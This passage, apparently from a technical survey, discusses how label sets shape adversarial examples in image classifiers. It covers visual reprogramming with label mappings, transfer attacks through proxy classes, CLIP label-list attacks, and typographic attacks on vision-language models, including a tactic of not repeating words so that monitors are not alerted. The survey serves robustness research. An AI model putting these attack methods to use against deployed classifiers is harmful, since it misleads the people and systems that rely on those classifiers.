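Li and colleagues' main results for framed pictures average 68.6%, higher than those in the table, but they enlarged the pictures and compared their results with figures from earlier work that did not enlarge them. The table uses their like-for-like test, in which the one-pass method beats BLM+ by 8 points and falls slightly behind the learned layer. In a matched test with programs laid over the picture instead of around it, the one-pass method averaged 69.1%, the learned layer 60.8% and BLM+ 50.7%.

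### Hierarchies and written labels

Li and colleagues compare their method with several others, including Dual-Granularity Alignment, which Wu and colleagues published in 2026. It reprograms CLIP using a hierarchy of label meanings and image features at several scales. With 16 training pictures for each type of flower in Flowers102, it reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for the Bayesian matrix and 94.0% for the one-pass method. Its results varied by several points between runs, so the gap to the one-pass method is uncertain. It took almost two hours to train, while the one-pass method took 17 seconds. It is unclear from these results how much the hierarchy contributed, because Dual-Granularity Alignment also differs from the Bayesian matrix in other ways.

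CLIP changes the mapping problem because a user can give it the new labels as text. Chen and colleagues therefore applied their iterative method to the wording of the labels. For flowers, it chose phrases such as "a close-up photo of a buttercup", and accuracy rose from 70.0% to 83.7%. *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (2026) merges the text descriptions and the mapping into one linear classifier after training. If the user writes "cat" and "dog" as the only labels, no mapping is needed, and a wrong label is the same as a wrong answer.

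### Whether paired labels share a meaning

Frequency counts favour labels that the classifier confuses with the new class, which may not be close in meaning. Chen and colleagues' iterative mapping paired "marigold" with "orange", which matches the flower in colour and shape. It also paired "spear thistle" with "cardoon". Chen and colleagues explain this pairing by colour and shape too, although the cardoon is a relative of the thistles.

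In Cai and colleagues' matrices, the labels with the highest weights were dog breeds for "dog", snakes and artichokes for "edamame", and labels such as "hay" and "komondor" (a dog with a corded coat) for the texture "fibrous". The matches became closer during training. For "marigold", the leading labels changed from "reef" and "teddy" to "cauliflower" and "pineapple".

These are examples the researchers selected, so they do not show how many pairs are related. They suggest that a mapping learned from outputs matches labels by meaning when both label sets name the same things, and by appearance otherwise. A program can also succeed without either kind of similarity, as one did when it reached 73.5% on house numbers with random labels.

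### Cats and dogs in four arrangements

The mapping affects the verdict. For example, suppose a user wants an ImageNet classifier to tell cats from dogs and submits a photograph of a basenji. The original task is to name the breed, and the new task is to say whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

| Arrangement | Output label | User reads | Original task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breed labels pooled by meaning, no program | Basenji | Dog | Right | Right |
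| Breed labels pooled by meaning, helpful program | Basenji | Dog | Right | Right |
| Unrelated labels, with a program | Bucket | Dog | Wrong | Right |
| Inverted labels, with a program | Tabby | Dog | Wrong | Right |

A user can pool a classifier's labels without an adversarial program by reading every dog breed as "dog" and every cat breed as "cat". If the classifier labels a dog of another breed "whippet", the breed is wrong but the answer "dog" is right. Nobody has perturbed the picture, so any wrong label is an ordinary test error.

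**Pooled labels with a program.** Suppose the classifier labels a bare photograph of a basenji "tabby", and a learned frame changes the output to "basenji". The frame corrects a mistake in both tasks, but the prediction-change definition would still count the framed picture as adversarial because the output changed. Chen and colleagues mention a related technique called "unadversarial learning", which adds patterns to images to help a classifier work under unfamiliar conditions.

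A helpful program can still make the classifier worse at its original task. Its training rewards any dog label for a dog, so it might push every dog towards "whippet". The user would get almost perfect answers on the new task, while the classifier would get most breeds wrong. These errors would be a side effect that the user doesn't need.

Suppose the user chooses unrelated labels, using "bucket" to mean "dog" and "teapot" to mean "cat", and trains a program to make the classifier output them. Every correct answer then requires the classifier to output a false label. For a picture of a basenji, it must output "bucket", even though ImageNet has a label for basenjis.

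With inverted labels, the user reads "tabby" as "dog" and "basenji" as "cat". If the program fails and the classifier labels an image of a basenji "basenji", the label is correct, but the user wrongly reads it as "cat". If the classifier outputs only these two labels and the user's answers are right 95% of the time, the classifier names the wrong animal 95% of the time.

### What overlap changes

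Where the label sets overlap, a picture from the new task also has a correct label in the original task, so one can compare the output with both that label and the answer the user wants. If the output is correct for the picture and translates into the answer the user wants, the program has produced ordinary reuse. If the output is incorrect but still translates into that answer, the network has both misclassified the picture in the original task and been successfully repurposed for the new one.

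The framed basenji meets the definition by intent, in the same way as a digit hidden in a photograph. The classifier would probably have labelled the bare photograph correctly, and the user trained a program to replace that label with "bucket", which is plainly false. The user could have avoided the mistake by choosing another mapping, but with this one they can succeed only by causing it. A defender of the user might say that the label is only incidentally false, since the user would be equally happy with a true one. That defence worked for the framed digit, whose label would have been false with or without the program, but it is weaker for the basenji.

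The resemblance to a standard attack is even closer when the labels are inverted. An attacker who wants dogs to be classified as "tabby" could minimise the same loss and obtain the same frame. The only difference in reprogramming is that the user reads "tabby" as "dog" after the classifier has made its mistake.

This determines whether the classifier erred, but some definitions also limit the size of the change. A wide frame of bright colours may exceed the distance that Petersen and Zech allow, which would put it outside their definition even though the label is false. The program must also leave the picture recognisable. If a pattern completely hides the basenji, the picture no longer has a correct breed label, and the case is again like that of the framed digit.

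### Partial overlap

Label sets often overlap only in part. Suppose the user counts both "tiger" and the cat breeds as "cat", and someone submits a photograph of a tiger. The classifier outputs "tiger", and the user reads this as "cat". That reading is right if "cat" means any member of the cat family and wrong if it means a pet. The classifier's label is correct in the original task under either definition. The uncertainty is in the new task, and the user can remove it by defining "cat" more precisely.

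The reverse case is a photograph of a tabby that a program causes the classifier to label "tiger". The user still reads "cat", which is correct, but the label is false because ImageNet has a label for tabbies. The error might be small enough to fall within a similarity threshold, but it would still be an error. CIFAR-10 provides a real example. If the classifier labels a small picture of a car "moving van", the mapping can translate this into "automobile", so the user gets the right answer even though the label is wrong.

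Some breeds have no ImageNet label. OxfordPets includes the hairless Sphynx, but ImageNet has only a handful of labels for domestic cats, and none of them names that breed. Most ImageNet labels are still clearly false for a Sphynx, so an arbitrary mapping to "bucket" is a misclassification. "Egyptian cat" is at least the right animal, and is a misclassification only if the original task requires the exact breed rather than the best available label. The marigold classified as "orange" is further from ImageNet's labels, which include no marigold and few flowers of any kind.

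### Attacks on a reprogrammed classifier

Someone other than the user may attack a reprogrammed classifier by perturbing a picture so that the user reads the wrong answer. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness*, measure the adversarial risk of the whole system, including the program and the label mapping. They use the corrupted-instance definition, with the new task's labels in place of the original ones. The attacker perturbs the new picture before the user adds the program.

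The same perturbation can be adversarial in one task but not the other. Changing "basenji" to "whippet" causes an error in the original task, but if the breed labels are pooled, the answer is still "dog". Most of the attacked dog photographs in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* kept a canine label, so a user who pooled the breeds would still have classified them correctly. However, those attacks did not target the boundary between cats and dogs, as an attacker who knew the mapping would.

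The result is the opposite when the labels are inverted, so that the user reads "tabby" as "dog" and "basenji" as "cat". The program makes the classifier label a picture of a basenji "tabby", so the user correctly reads "dog". If an attacker's perturbation changes the output back to "basenji", the user reads "cat". The picture is then an adversarial example for the new task because the classifier's label is correct for the original task.

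Zhou and colleagues tested reprogrammed ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. Their attacks used 20 gradient steps and changed each pixel value by at most 4/255. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with XCiT-S12, a vision transformer, and a program laid over the whole picture. Each cell gives the accuracy under attack, with the accuracy on clean pictures in brackets. "Robust" means that the network was trained on adversarial examples from ImageNet.

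| Mapping | Ordinary network | Robust network | Robust network, program trained on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00% (70.13%) | 4.00% (49.60%) | 21.92% (35.19%) |
| Frequency | 0.10% (88.43%) | 20.87% (66.64%) | 28.91% (55.64%) |
| Iterative | 0.12% (87.98%) | 23.40% (71.65%) | 25.62% (44.29%) |
| Learned layer | 12.09% (93.84%) | 38.52% (91.96%) | 57.09% (89.62%) |

Zhou and colleagues found that reprogramming an ordinary network gave almost no protection against adversarial examples, whichever one-to-one label mapping they used. Reprogramming a robust network preserved part of its robustness on the new task. Training the program on adversarial images added more, but usually reduced accuracy on clean images.

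On CIFAR-10, with the robust network and ordinary program training, frequency mapping preserved about five times as much accuracy under attack as random mapping. This could mean that resistance carries over better when the new labels correspond to related original ones. For traffic signs, which have little in common with ImageNet's labels, all three one-to-one mappings left between 5% and 6% accuracy under attack. But the advantage on CIFAR-10 almost disappeared when Zhou and colleagues put the program in a frame. Random mapping preserved 19.55% and frequency mapping 19.71%, so related labels alone do not guarantee an advantage.

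Zhou and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the risk in the new task. It is the sum of four terms:

- the original network's own risk under attack, measured with a safety margin;
- a measure of how differently attacks affect the original and new tasks, which depends on the program and the mapping;
- the risk in the new task if the user reprogrammed the most robust network available instead;
- a constant, equal to that best network's risk in the original task.

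If the two tasks are identical and the user changes neither the inputs nor the labels, the second term is zero. Choosing a robust network lowers the first term. The theorem is consistent with the experiments, but it can't be used to predict how much protection a particular mapping will give, because lowering the limit doesn't guarantee a lower risk.

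## Attacks between classifiers with different label sets

In most experiments on transfer, the surrogate and the attacked classifier have learned the same label set. An attacker who wants the output "snake" can perturb a picture until the surrogate labels it "snake", and then submit it to the attacked classifier. In practice, the surrogate may not have a "snake" label.

Theoretical work often makes the same assumption. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, prove an upper limit on how badly a targeted attack can fail. Leaving out a minor term, it is

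failure on the attacked classifier ≤ failure on the surrogate + D,

where D is the largest disagreement, on the perturbed images, between any two classifiers that perform the original task well. The theorem requires the surrogate and the attacked classifier to belong to this group. If one has the label "lizard" and the other has "snake", they perform different tasks, and nobody can measure their disagreement without first deciding which labels correspond.

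### A surrogate without the chosen label

Inkawhich and colleagues tested whether a targeted attack can succeed when the surrogate lacks the chosen label. They combined 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as "bird" and "big cat", and divided these into two lists of 15. They trained two networks on one list to serve as surrogates, and attacked six networks of various designs trained on the other list.

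The researchers divided the classes in two ways. In the test with more overlap, the surrogates learned house cats, lizards and small vehicles, while the attacked classifiers learned big cats, snakes and large vehicles. In the test with less overlap, the surrogates' classes included all the dogs, and the attacked classifiers' classes included all the cats.

The attack has three steps:

1. Run pictures from each of the surrogate's classes through the attacked classifier and count the labels it gives them. The table of counts is the class correspondence matrix.
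2. Find a surrogate class whose pictures often receive the chosen label. This is the proxy class.
3. Take a picture of something else, use the surrogate to perturb it towards the proxy class, and submit it to the attacked classifier.

Suppose the attacked classifier has no label for lizards and labels 80 out of 100 lizard pictures "snake". An attacker who wants the output "snake" can then use "lizard" as the proxy. The method depends on the classifier having no "none of these" output. Frequency mapping in reprogramming uses a similar count, but to interpret outputs rather than choose the direction of a perturbation.

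The attacker needs only the top label for each unperturbed picture. The matrices looked much the same for networks of different designs, so the attacker could keep using the same matrix after the owner replaced the network. Most of the strong correspondences were intuitive, and Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that an attacker might guess them without sending the network any pictures.

A single proxy is not always available. *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies* (2022) gives the example of an attacked classifier with the labels "batteries" and "alarm clock". ImageNet has no class for batteries but several for clocks, including "analog clock", "digital clock" and "wall clock". The paper therefore uses sample pictures to give each class a soft label, which can combine several of the surrogate's labels.

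### Output layer and inner layers

Inkawhich and colleagues compared two ways of perturbing a picture towards the proxy class. The output-layer attack lowers the surrogate's loss for that class, as in an ordinary targeted attack. The feature attack works on the surrogate's inner layers. Small additional models use the values in each layer to estimate how likely the picture is to belong to the proxy class, and the attack raises these estimates in several layers at once. It also pushes the layers' values away from those of the original picture.

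They expected the feature attack to transfer better. The exact boundary between "lizard" and the surrogate's other labels is irrelevant to a classifier that has none of those labels, but both networks may respond to scaly skin.

The table shows results for the test with more overlap, averaged over the six attacked classifiers. Before the attack, these classifiers labelled every picture correctly. Both attacks used the 16/255 bound.

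| Chosen label | Proxy | Chosen label reached, output-layer attack | Chosen label reached, feature attack | Any wrong label, feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any dog | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% | 75.4% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% | 69.8% |
| Big cat | House cat | 11.3% | 54.1% | 74.1% |
| Beetle | Other insect | 8.1% | 32.0% | 68.0% |
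| Crab | Turtle | 6.6% | 25.1% | 62.3% |
| Crab | Fish | 5.8% | 25.0% | 61.3% |
| Monkey | Weasel family | 4.5% | 13.7% | 63.4% |
| Clothing | Musical instrument | 8.0% | 8.9% | 42.5% |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% | 45.9% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% | 59.9% |

The feature attack did better for every pair. Its highest rate, 69.2%, comes from a slightly easier test, because Inkawhich and colleagues accepted either "terrier" or "retriever" as "any dog". For vehicles, snakes and big cats, the attack had to produce one particular label.

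Boats and large vehicles are both vehicles, but the attack using the boat proxy produced the chosen label, "large vehicle", on only 2.1% of the pictures. The attack caused a mistake on about 60% of the pictures, so if the wrong outputs had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong labels, about 4% of the pictures would have received "large vehicle".

In the test with less overlap, the highest success rate was 44.8%, for attacks targeting "large vehicle" with a train as the proxy. Attacks succeeded in 44.4% of cases with insects as the proxy for "spider", 22.5% with a spaniel for "house cat", and only 5.6% with fruit for "fungus".

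All of these pairs had shown strong correspondences on unperturbed pictures. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a strong correspondence is not sufficient for a successful attack. They suspect it is necessary, but they attacked only the pairs with the strongest correspondences, so their experiments do not test this.

Success can also depend on which class is the proxy. With a spider as the proxy, the attack reached "beetle" in 5.7% of cases, but with a beetle as the proxy, it reached "spider" in 27.8%. A similarity score such as Wu–Palmer is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference. But the two rates come from different tests, so the other labels available to the attacked classifiers also differed.

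The attack's success also depends on the original picture. When the attacker wanted "snake" and used a lizard as the proxy, 84% of the monkey pictures received that label, compared with 32% of the clothing pictures.

A weak proxy can still help an attacker who can query the attacked classifier. With a monkey as the proxy for the weasel family, the feature attack alone succeeded in 24% of cases. Inkawhich and colleagues then used up to 1,000 queries per picture to estimate the attacked classifier's gradient and improve the perturbation, which raised the success rate to 81%. The same number of queries without the proxy succeeded in 30% of cases.

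### From objects to places

Inkawhich and colleagues also used ImageNet networks to attack classifiers trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They selected 20 pairs of labels. Eight have the same meaning in both label sets, such as "carousel", and twelve are merely related, such as "ocean deep" and "coral reef". The averages below are arithmetic from their published rates, with equal weight for each pair:

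| Relation between the labels | Pairs | Chosen label reached, feature attack | Range across pairs | Any wrong label, feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 8 | 43.7% | 20.9% to 80.8% | 88.8% |
| Related | 12 | 26.4% | 6.6% to 59.5% | 83.7% |

A shared label raised the average success rate by 17 percentage points, but changed the proportion of pictures that received any wrong label by only 5 points. An attacker who will accept any mistake therefore needs a shared label much less.

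The ranges overlap considerably. With "mountain tent" as the proxy, the attack reached "campsite" in 59.5% of cases, a higher rate than for five of the eight shared labels. It reached "barn", which is on both lists, only 20.9% of the time. "Beacon" and "lighthouse" are almost synonyms, but the attack succeeded on that pair just 12.7% of the time. Relatedness helps on average but doesn't reliably predict the result for a particular pair. The size of the average advantage is also uncertain, because there were only 20 pairs and the researchers had picked them for seeming promising.

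### Which label set decides

Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a monkey towards the label "lizard", and the attacked classifier labels it "snake". In the test with more overlap, the attacked classifiers have a label for monkeys. If the photograph still shows a monkey, "snake" is a mistake and the photograph is an adversarial example for that classifier.

The surrogate labels the same picture "lizard", but it has no label for monkeys. The picture therefore has no correct label for the surrogate, like the framed digit. An image can be an adversarial example for one classifier and fall outside the task of another.

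The surrogate's label set affects how difficult the perturbation is to find, but whether "snake" is the right label for a monkey depends only on the picture and the attacked classifier's task. Correctness is judged the same way when the attack misses its chosen label. If the boat proxy makes a classifier label a monkey "computer" instead of "large vehicle", the targeted attack has failed, but the output is still wrong and the attacker designed the picture to cause a mistake.

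Researchers can apply this rule only if they know the attacked classifier's labels. When they do not, as in Zhao, Dang and Larson's test on Google Cloud Vision, they have to judge the outputs by their meaning.

### Labels supplied at test time

For some classifiers, the label set is not fixed even after training. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, write its output as a function of both the image x and a list of labels V:

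f(x, V) = the label w in V with the highest cos(I(x), T("a photo of a w")).

Here I and T are the image and text networks, and the cosine measures how closely the vectors they output point in the same direction. Each choice of V gives a different classifier, and the user can change V without retraining either network.

Even the wording of the labels affects accuracy. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) reports CLIP's accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 images and classes with the ten labels written in four languages. It was 89.0% in English, 86.0% in French, 33.7% in Chinese and 9.1% in Swahili, which is no better than guessing.

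### A worked list

Suppose someone slightly perturbs a photograph of a mug. The table gives invented similarities between the picture and four labels:

| Label | Original picture | Perturbed picture |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Cup | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Bowl | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Turnip | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The outputs depend on which of these labels the user supplies:

| Label list | Output for the original | Output for the perturbed picture | Verdict on the perturbed picture |
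|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, bowl, turnip | Cup | Cup | Right, because the list has no better label |
| Mug, cup, bowl, turnip | Mug | Cup | Wrong, if the task separates mugs from cups |
| Mug, bowl, turnip | Mug | Mug | Right |
| Bowl, turnip | Bowl | Bowl | No label on the list fits |

The classifier labels the perturbed picture of a mug "cup" whether or not "mug" is on its list of labels. This output is correct if the list lacks "mug" and wrong if the list includes it, although the picture, the perturbation and the network's weights are the same. Removing "cup" from the full list makes the attack fail. An attacker who does not know the list therefore cannot tell whether the perturbation will cause a mistake.

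The user could also declare "mug" and "cup" equivalent, as Volkov and colleagues do with overlapping ImageNet labels. "Cup" would then be a correct label for a mug. The correct label therefore depends on which distinctions the user intends to make, as well as on the list of labels.

If a classifier's label set lacks the correct label, another label is acceptable only if it is also true of the object. "Cup" becomes acceptable for a mug when the set lacks "mug" because, in ordinary usage, a mug is a kind of cup. "Whippet" is still false for a basenji, even if the set lacks "basenji".

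### Labels chosen to cause errors

The small differences in this example are realistic. In a sample of 15 CIFAR-100 classes, Ren and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.26 between pictures and their correct labels, compared with 0.20 over all pairs of pictures and labels. The median gap between the correct label and the most similar wrong label was 0.005, so a new label only slightly more similar to the picture than that wrong label can change the output.

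When the list of possible labels contained only the five insect names from CIFAR-100, CLIP labelled 81.2% of the insect pictures correctly. Adding the other 95 class names reduced accuracy on the same pictures to 57.0%. For flowers, accuracy fell by an average of only about half a percentage point as the list grew.

Ren and colleagues then searched for three extra labels that would reduce accuracy the most. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" to the ten CIFAR-10 labels lowered accuracy by 52.7 percentage points, without any change to the pictures.

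Some of these new outputs may be correct. "Equidae", the family that includes horses, is a correct but unusual label for a horse. But horses make up only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, so they can account for at most 10 percentage points of the fall. "Automobile insurance" is a wrong label for a car. "Bitmap" is harder to judge, because every picture in the collection is technically a bitmap, but the label does not name the object in the picture.

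In this attack, the adversary designs the list rather than the image. The definition by intent can cover the attack if the list counts as part of the input, as the formula f(x, V) suggests it should. The definitions that compare x with a perturbed x′ do not cover it, because the image does not change.

Language models that classify text can even give an answer that isn't on the list of labels. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that must choose from six emotions, including "Joy", and answers "Happy". Exact matching would count this as an error, although the two words mean nearly the same. The researchers group such answers under broader labels such as "Positive". An attack that changes the broader label must also change the specific one, but a change from "Joy" to "Happy" does not change the broader label.

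### Label lists and robustness

Dong and colleagues found that image perturbations can transfer between broad and specific label sets used with the same network. Keeping the label set secret is therefore not a reliable defence.

The same specific labels can also fit into several trees of broader categories. When Dong and colleagues trained with five trees instead of one, average accuracy over 15 datasets rose from 44.3% to 45.4% under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 1/255. This small gain came from varying the broader labels while the specific ones stayed the same.

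*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), a study of concept bottlenecks, reports that classifiers are generally more robust when their classes are less similar. Concept bottlenecks are classifiers that first score human-readable concepts and then use these scores to choose a label. Changing the number of concepts affected the measured robustness, but gave concept bottlenecks no consistent advantage over a standard classifier. Exact-match scoring may explain part of the apparent weakness on similar classes.

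### Written words as perturbations

Because CLIP connects images with text, it is also vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone puts a misleading word on a picture or an object. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies such attacks on household robots, traces the discovery to Gabriel Goh and colleagues, who found that CLIP often classified an object as whatever was handwritten on its label. It also cites the SCAM benchmark, in which these attacks reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

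These attacks fit the definition by intent, but not definitions that require an imperceptible change, because the word is easy to see. If someone attaches a note reading "turnip" to a mug and CLIP outputs "turnip", the output is wrong if the task is to name the object but right if the task is to read the note.

A word written on an image can make a classifier choose a wrong label other than that word. Wang, Zhao and Larson wrote one-word ImageNet labels on photographs that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, had classified correctly. They chose each word from a set of 579 and placed it at eight positions in each picture. In a "non-negligible number of cases", the new label was neither the original label nor the written word. A targeted measure, which counts only outputs that match the written word, would miss these errors. The researchers leave open whether the word's meaning or only its visual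 presence causes them.

This resembles a perturbation towards a proxy class, which can also cause a mistake without producing the chosen label. But the written words were all on OpenCLIP's list of labels, so a missing label cannot explain why the output differed from the word.

In one test, Wang, Zhao and Larson used each word only once, because repeated words might alert someone monitoring the incoming pictures. A larger proportion of the errors matched the written word when the network represented that word as similar to the picture than when the word was random. The successful pairs included related ones, such as the word "ballplayer" on a picture of a baseball, and unrelated ones, such as "sidewinder", a snake, on a picture of a pizza.

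Choosing similar words could also produce false successes. For a picture from the class "sunglasses", the most similar available word might be the overlapping label "sunglass", and that output would count as a successful attack.

The number of labels offered to the model affects what such an experiment can measure. When Wang, Zhao and Larson attacked InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, they offered it only the correct label and the word written on the image, so every error counted as a targeted success. Accuracy fell from 62% to 49% with random words and from 63% to 39% with similar ones. The targeted success rates were therefore 51% and 61%, but the attacks added only 13 and 24 percentage points, because the model had already chosen the wrong option for more than a third of the clean pictures.

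Recent defences try to find and suppress the parts of the network that respond to writing. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) does this without further training, and reports substantial improvements in object classification and in answering questions about images. The test sets for such defences vary widely. The test sets in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) include one with 171 pictures in 19 categories and another with 1,000 pictures in 100 categories. Since CLIP's accuracy can fall as the list of labels grows, a defence's scores with 19 and 100 labels are not directly comparable.
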